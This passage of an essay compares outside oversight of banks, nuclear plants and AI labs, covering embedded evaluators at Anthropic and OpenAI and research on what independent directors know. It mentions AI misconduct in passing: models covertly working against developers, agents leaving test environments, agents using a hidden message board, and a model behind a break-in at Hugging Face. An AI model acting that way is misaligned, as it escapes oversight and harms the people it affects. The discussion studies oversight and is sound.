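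The directors' delay in checking Fastow's pay is the hardest thing for them to explain, because they knew they should check it. In October 2000, one board committee agreed that another should review what he earned from the partnerships, but the review apparently never took place. Some witnesses thought asking him would have been intrusive, but Powers and Troubh saw nothing wrong with requesting his tax return from the partnerships. Directors asked Fastow a year later, after newspapers had written about the partnerships, and his figures broadly matched the documents investigators later saw.

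## Outside inspectors at banks, nuclear plants and AI labs

At Enron, the chief executive and the general counsel chose who would investigate Watkins's complaint and agreed on what the investigators would leave out. Executives at a large American bank have much less control over who inspects them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, keeps examiners at the biggest national banks all year. By law, the examiners can look into any of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. The chief executive does not hire them and cannot dismiss them, and they write directly to the bank's directors about the problems they find.

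### What Wells Fargo's directors and examiners missed

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to the OCC, another federal regulator and the city of Los Angeles. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts customers had not asked for. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for such abuses since 2011.

The bank's independent directors then investigated with the help of a law firm, Shearman & Sterling, which conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. According to the directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, published in April 2017, management told the board's risk committee in May 2015 that it had dismissed 230 employees, but gave no total for the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, spoke to the full board that October, and directors later felt that she had played down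 the problem. They learned the figure of 5,300 only through the settlements, sixteen months after management reported 230.

A director could have caught this by asking which dismissals the 230 covered and how many there were in total. Tolstedt did not give the investigators an interview. Her lawyer rejected the report's conclusions and said a full and fair examination of the facts would lead to different ones.

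The OCC published a review the same month criticizing its own supervision of the bank. By January 2010, its examiners knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales targets. They asked Tolstedt about the number, and she replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. Although the examiners had far more power than any outside director, the reviewers found no evidence that they followed up on her answer by looking into the cause of the complaints or making the bank do so.

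In 2023 Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of Wells Fargo's retail bank, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. A May 2015 memo to examiners had left out how many employees were fired or resigned during investigations into sales abuses. The examiners therefore lacked much the same figure as the bank's directors, at about the same time. When examiners get their information from the same executives as the board, their silence does not corroborate what those executives say, though directors may find it reassuring.

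### Nuclear plants inspect each other

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and rate the plant. INPO briefs the utility's executives and directors on the results but keeps its reports confidential. Insurers take the ratings into account, so a bad rating raises the utility's premiums.

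INPO has no legal power to shut a plant, but it can be much blunter about managers than a government inspector usually is. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes one case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had been criticizing the plant for years. In early 1988 it took its criticism to the top of the utility, Philadelphia Electric, and blamed senior management as well as the operators. The chairman and the president both left soon afterward.

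That is about as close as an outside inspector comes to telling directors that they have the wrong chief executive. But INPO was judging how the executives ran a plant, based on years of poor operations, and did not have to decide whether they were honest.

Nuclear inspectors can also be misled. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC, which has inspectors based at every plant, had caught it in time. The plant's operator later paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information.

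### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a lab. Dario Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, in a passage quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six evaluators, with company equipment and a workspace. They can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

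Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto publication. This is an improvement on earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published in October, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked that review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts.

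METR's first large assessment under the newer terms examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

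Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to explain how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Unlike the public, Anthropic's directors have a right to inspect the company records that this evidence came from.

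The most useful result for a director came from comparing the risk report Anthropic published in August with its private version. The public version described a large gain in research speed from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

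METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with the company's own estimate, but it left out a doubt that the company had written down. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

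In an article published a month before the METR announcement, Gyges says he thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is badly misleading. He argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the labs, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

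METR's willingness to publish an inconvenient number counts somewhat against the first part of this criticism. The point about revocation is harder to answer, since a bank cannot remove the OCC's examiners. Anthropic would get bad publicity if it ended METR's access, and that is probably METR's main protection.

METR was once more modest about its role, saying in the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work inside the labs was still limited in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on a month-long pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. xAI did not take part.

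Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators not to depend on it financially, so a director might reasonably ask how this investment is compatible with that requirement.

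### Four assessors at OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later, the company set out principles for assessors that give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

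| Assessor | What it examines | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and monitoring data |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some of what it learns |
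| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Versions of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records; METR sets its own priorities |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the choice of assessors but thinks the terms of these assignments fall short of Altman's promise. He describes Goodfire's role as closer to contract work. Transluce agrees about the access, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access.

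Critics objected most to the limits on talking to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

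Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe its own limits as essential, and Apollo has already used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

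Apollo's new terms are still better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. The new terms do not let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

OpenAI entered these arrangements voluntarily and can decline to renew them. Transluce's six-week assessment began in early December, and it and OpenAI plan a more complete one in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism in the first report.

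### Whether directors get the findings

A bank examiner gives the board a full report, which the law keeps from the public. By contrast, METR's work at Anthropic leads to public conclusions with little of the evidence. It is unclear whether METR also gives a fuller version to Anthropic's directors or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust could probably ask for one, since it can reportedly request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

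Among evaluators at the two labs, Transluce has the clearest route to directors. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's protocols for the program include rules on oversight and disputes, so the other three assessors may have a similar route.

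Kolter's committee will sometimes learn things from Transluce that the public cannot. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was one of those. The committee would see such results without relying on OpenAI's staff to summarize them. For part-time directors with no known staff of their own, this is probably the best source of information they have gained since the restructuring.

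Inspectors' findings will help only if the people who receive them act on them. The OCC's examiners had 700 complaints about Wells Fargo for six years before the bank's settlement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing models.

### Internal audit

An outside evaluator may leave after six weeks. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a more permanent team of internal auditors in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board, usually through its audit committee, and are independent of senior management.

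Schuett uses a standard model in which a company has three lines of defense. At an AI lab, the researchers who build a model would also manage its risks. Risk and compliance specialists would advise and challenge them. Internal auditors would test whether both groups were doing their jobs and report to the directors. They might check whether staff ran every test that the lab's safety framework requires, and whether the summary sent to the board matches the results. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could contact the internal auditors.

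He acknowledges that auditors slow people down, that management can capture them, and that they may not be good enough to spot a bad practice. Wells Fargo's internal auditors reported to a board committee. They generally found that the bank's controls for catching sales abuses worked, but did not try to find out why there were so many abuses.

Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as most large listed companies do, and Microsoft's framework for dangerous AI capabilities makes that work subject to internal audit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a European code of practice under which someone such as a head of internal audit should assure the board that the company is managing the most serious AI risks properly. But no frontier lab appears to have published evidence that its internal auditors test its safety evaluations and report the results to independent directors. A lab could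 have such a team without announcing it, and directors could find out by asking to meet its head.

### Systems, logs and honesty

Inspectors are most effective when a company has made a specific claim that they can check against records. They can rerun a test, read the transcripts, check that monitoring was switched on, or count how often agents left their test environment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that even these checks are ready to be called auditing. She argues that companies rarely make standardized claims about losing control of AI, and that there are no settled methods for testing such claims. An evaluator may therefore truthfully report that a lab followed its own procedure without knowing whether the procedure works.

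None of the evaluators has the job of judging whether an executive is candid. The complaints against Altman in 2023 give a rough idea of what they might have caught:

- Altman reportedly told directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. An evaluator with access to that board's records could have seen that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the required approval. An evaluator might have found this in usage logs, if Microsoft's systems were within the scope of the assessment.
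- Altman owned the Startup Fund. No evaluator of AI models would have had a reason to look.
- By Murati's account, Altman and Kwon told her different things about the legal department's opinion. An evaluator could have confirmed that GPT-4 Turbo later went through review, but not what Altman had said to Murati.

In the first case, the evaluator would have shown that a statement was wrong, but the directors would still have had to decide whether Altman knew it was wrong.

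An evaluator who works in the building for months will probably also hear things about the people who run the company. METR's staff cannot put anyone under oath, and an offhand remark over lunch is second-hand evidence. Transluce could take such a remark to the Safety and Security Committee. If an employee who was not on OpenAI's approved list wanted to talk to Apollo about an executive, they could not say much before Apollo had to tell OpenAI about the conversation.

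## What research finds about how much outside directors know

Directors still judge executives mostly on information from the executives themselves and from staff who choose to come forward. Economists have tried to work out how much outside directors at ordinary companies learn this way, mostly using data from before 2010.

### Why a tougher board may hear less

A board has two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira built a mathematical model in which the second job interferes with the first:

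1. The chief executive knows something about the company that the directors don't.
2. If the chief executive shares it, the directors can give better advice.
3. The same information lets the directors monitor more closely, so they are more likely to interfere.
4. The chief executive weighs the better advice against the extra interference, and may keep quiet.

An independent board monitors the chief executive more closely, so the chief executive has more to lose by sharing information with it. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off with a board that is friendly to management.

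In simplified form, the chief executive shares the information if

value of the advice > added chance of interference × cost of interference

Suppose a chief executive would lose 20 units of whatever they care about if the board interfered. Sharing information raises the chance of interference by 10 percentage points with a friendly board and 25 points with a tough one, so the expected loss is 2 units with the friendly board and 5 with the tough one. If the board's advice is worth 3 units, the chief executive will tell only the friendly board. They will tell both boards if it is worth 6 and neither if it is worth 1. The friendly board is better informed only when the value of the advice is between those two expected losses. Even then, a tough board might know more if it has other sources, such as staff or outside evaluators.

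This suggests a less sinister explanation for why OpenAI's directors heard so little before November 2023. A chief executive who expects objections may stop consulting directors without planning to deceive them. The directors then become more suspicious, which gives the chief executive another reason to avoid them. But the model only covers withholding information, so it doesn't explain Altman's reportedly inaccurate statement about the GPT-4 approvals.

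It also gives little reason to think a friendly board would learn about misconduct. A chief executive may tell the board about a merger or a delayed product to get its advice. A chief executive who has lied to a colleague gains little or nothing from the board's advice about the lie, and so won't tell even a friendly board. Directors could therefore know the business very well and still be wrong about the chief executive.

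Adams (2009) used a large survey of directors to examine whether advising encourages the exchange of information. The directors differed in how they saw their own roles, so a chief executive deciding what to share may see two boards with the same number of independent members differently.

### What directors' share trades suggest

People who know more about a company than other investors do can make money by trading its shares. In *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), Enrichetta Ravina and Paola Sapienza used these trading profits to estimate how much outside directors know. They assumed that executives know as much as anyone can, and compared the profits that outside directors and executives of the same company made on its shares.

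Ravina and Sapienza used trades that American executives and directors reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1986 to 2003, leaving out banks and utilities. The sample had about 528,000 trades by 94,000 people at more than 10,000 companies. They focused on purchases, because people often sell shares simply to spread risk or raise cash.

The table shows how far the purchases beat the market over the next 180 trading days.

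| Companies | Executives | Independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Quarter with the most volatile share prices | 31.8% | 26.9% |
| Strongest shareholder rights | About 1% | About 1% |
| Weakest shareholder rights | About 21% | About 15% |

On average, outside directors did nearly as well as executives. The gap was wider at the most volatile companies and at those with the weakest shareholder rights, though it did not widen steadily as volatility rose or rights weakened. At the companies with the strongest rights, neither outside directors nor executives clearly beat the market. Independent directors on audit committees did better than other independent directors at the same company, perhaps because they learn something from the accounts.

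Outside directors also beat the market when they sold shares shortly before a large fall in the share price or around a correction to the company's published earnings. Some of them apparently knew or suspected that something was wrong before shareholders did, which is encouraging, but they seem to have used that information to sell their own shares.

These results are the best evidence against the idea that executives keep outside directors completely uninformed. But in a typical company only about half of the independent directors traded in a given year, and those who didn't trade may have known less. A director could also profit by copying executives' purchases without understanding the reasons for them. The gap also depends on the method. It grew from about 2 percentage points to nearly 5 when Ravina and Sapienza stopped restricting the comparison to people at the same company.

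The larger problem for AI labs is that profits from trading shares measure only knowledge that moves the share price. A director might correctly expect a good quarter and have no idea that staff skipped a safety test. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 2026, and one company would have far too few trades to repeat the analysis anyway. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares, so this method could not measure their knowledge.

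### How often directors ask questions

Board minutes show what directors do with the information they get, but companies almost never let researchers read them. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) is based on the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake, covering one year for each company between 2007 and 2009.

The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, and recorded what each person said. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and classified nearly 2,500 decisions and updates. She noted whether the directors asked for more information, changed the proposal, and voted as the chief executive wanted.

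The directors disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the items, and took the initiative on about another 8%. Management gave them a single option to approve or reject in 99% of cases. Still, in 63% of meetings they asked for more, took the initiative, or declined to vote as the chief executive wanted.

At about six items per meeting, 8% is only roughly one request for information every two meetings. Zico Kolter described a similar pattern at OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, where requests for information were much more common than formal delays.

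A low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. Directors may have approved proposals because they were good, because management had changed them after private objections, or because no director knew enough to object. In one case Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe, a board wanted to cut the annual budget substantially. The chief executive replied that this came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget, which was recorded as agreement. At a second company, the board made a similar demand and the chief executive had to prepare a new budget.

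Another case concerns candor more directly. A board regularly received figures on how well the company was operating, until they became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that they had the wrong person, and some of them told the chief executive, who found a job elsewhere. The company publicly thanked the departing chief executive for a significant contribution.

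Those directors could notice when figures stopped arriving because they had been getting the same ones regularly, an advantage OpenAI's directors lacked in 2022. A director who has never received a monthly count of escaped agents, for example, won't notice its absence.

Government-controlled companies in Israel are an odd sample for judging an AI lab. Their directors earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, and their reappointment did not depend on how well they or the company performed. The chief executive could not be a director but attended virtually every meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out, however, that the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and composition, and that interviews with directors elsewhere had suggested similar behavior. The minutes also omit most of what directors and executives said to each other outside board meetings, where Toner, McCauley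 and D'Angelo did much of their checking.

### When outside directors help

It is hard to tell whether outside directors improve a company, because companies may add them when they are already struggling, which would make the directors look harmful. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) avoided this problem in *When are outside directors effective?* by studying companies that were required to add outside directors.

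After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and new stock-exchange rules required a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to change their boards. The researchers compared how the two groups performed afterward.

Duchin and colleagues also separated companies by how hard it was for outsiders to learn about them. Their 2007 draft lists three signs of difficulty: few financial analysts followed the company, the analysts' earnings forecasts were inaccurate, or the forecasts differed widely. The data covered nearly 2,900 companies from 1996 to 2005.

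Adding outside directors improved performance where information was easy to get and worsened it where information was hard to get. According to the draft, raising the share of outsiders by one standard deviation was associated with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher where information was easy to get and 2.2 points lower where it was hard, though the published figures may differ. The effects roughly canceled out on average, which may be why earlier researchers had trouble finding any.

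Because the new law forced companies to change their boards, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of boards would be. But companies with unpredictable earnings differ from others in many ways, and the law also changed other things. Analysts' forecasts are also only a stand-in for what directors know, since directors see papers that analysts don't.

The new rules also led boards to do more of their work in committees, without insiders in the room. *The changing nature of corporate board activity*, which covers 1996 to 2010, reports that committees carried out 36% of board activity before Sarbanes-Oxley and 47% afterward. This shift did not appear to make companies more valuable.

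Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, used the same rule changes to study whether the difficulty of getting information about a company is fixed. They concluded that companies can and do change how transparent they are to suit the needs of a new board. Duchin and colleagues' result is therefore less discouraging, because a company that is hard to understand when outside directors arrive may become easier to understand.

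### Is information costly at AI labs?

Frederick Tung, a law professor, argues in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (2011) that outside directors will be less effective, as monitors and as advisers, at companies that are harder for outsiders to get information about. AI labs look like a clear example. Their products change every few months, the labs choose most of their own safety tests, and few people outside can say what an unreleased model will do.

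OpenAI's 2023 crisis seems to fit the finding by Duchin and colleagues, since outside directors with little information made a decision that nearly destroyed the company. But the study measured financial performance, and OpenAI's directors had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. A well-informed safety committee that halted a lucrative model would also look like a failure on that measure.

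The researchers' measure of how hard it is for outsiders to learn about a company doesn't work very well for AI labs either. Alphabet would probably rate as easy to learn about because many analysts follow it. But those analysts are mostly trying to predict its earnings, and a safety finding at Google DeepMind still has to get through several layers of management to reach a director.

Some directors have expertise that makes it easier for them to become informed. Kolter and Paul Christiano can read a safety evaluation at OpenAI without waiting for an executive to explain it. Most outside directors can't, which is a strong reason to appoint people with this kind of expertise.

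The drawback of expert directors is that people who know the field tend to know each other. Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two shared, for example, a university, a home region, an academic discipline or an industry. Formally independent directors with such ties were worse monitors on several measures, including the chief executive's pay. An AI researcher on an AI lab's board is likely to share at least a discipline with some of its leaders. But overseeing pay is very different from overseeing model safety, and a board that avoided all such ties might have nobody who understood the technology, so the expertise is probably worth the risk. It would still make sense for a director from outside the field to lead any inquiry into an executive.

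Labs also keep extensive written records, including test results, transcripts of what models did, changes to code and staff messages. These records can show what happened unless someone deletes them, so it takes little effort to answer a precise question, such as whether a particular test took place before a release. The records are much less useful to a director who doesn't know what to ask. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI's records could not help leaders who did not know that agents were using a message board.

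Much of the difficulty concerns the models, and judging executives may be no harder at an AI lab than at a bank. OpenAI's former directors didn't need technical knowledge to ask for paperwork or compare people's accounts of events. An expert like Christiano might quickly spot a badly designed safety test, but to find out whether a chief executive had misreported a lawyer's advice, he would still have to call the lawyer.
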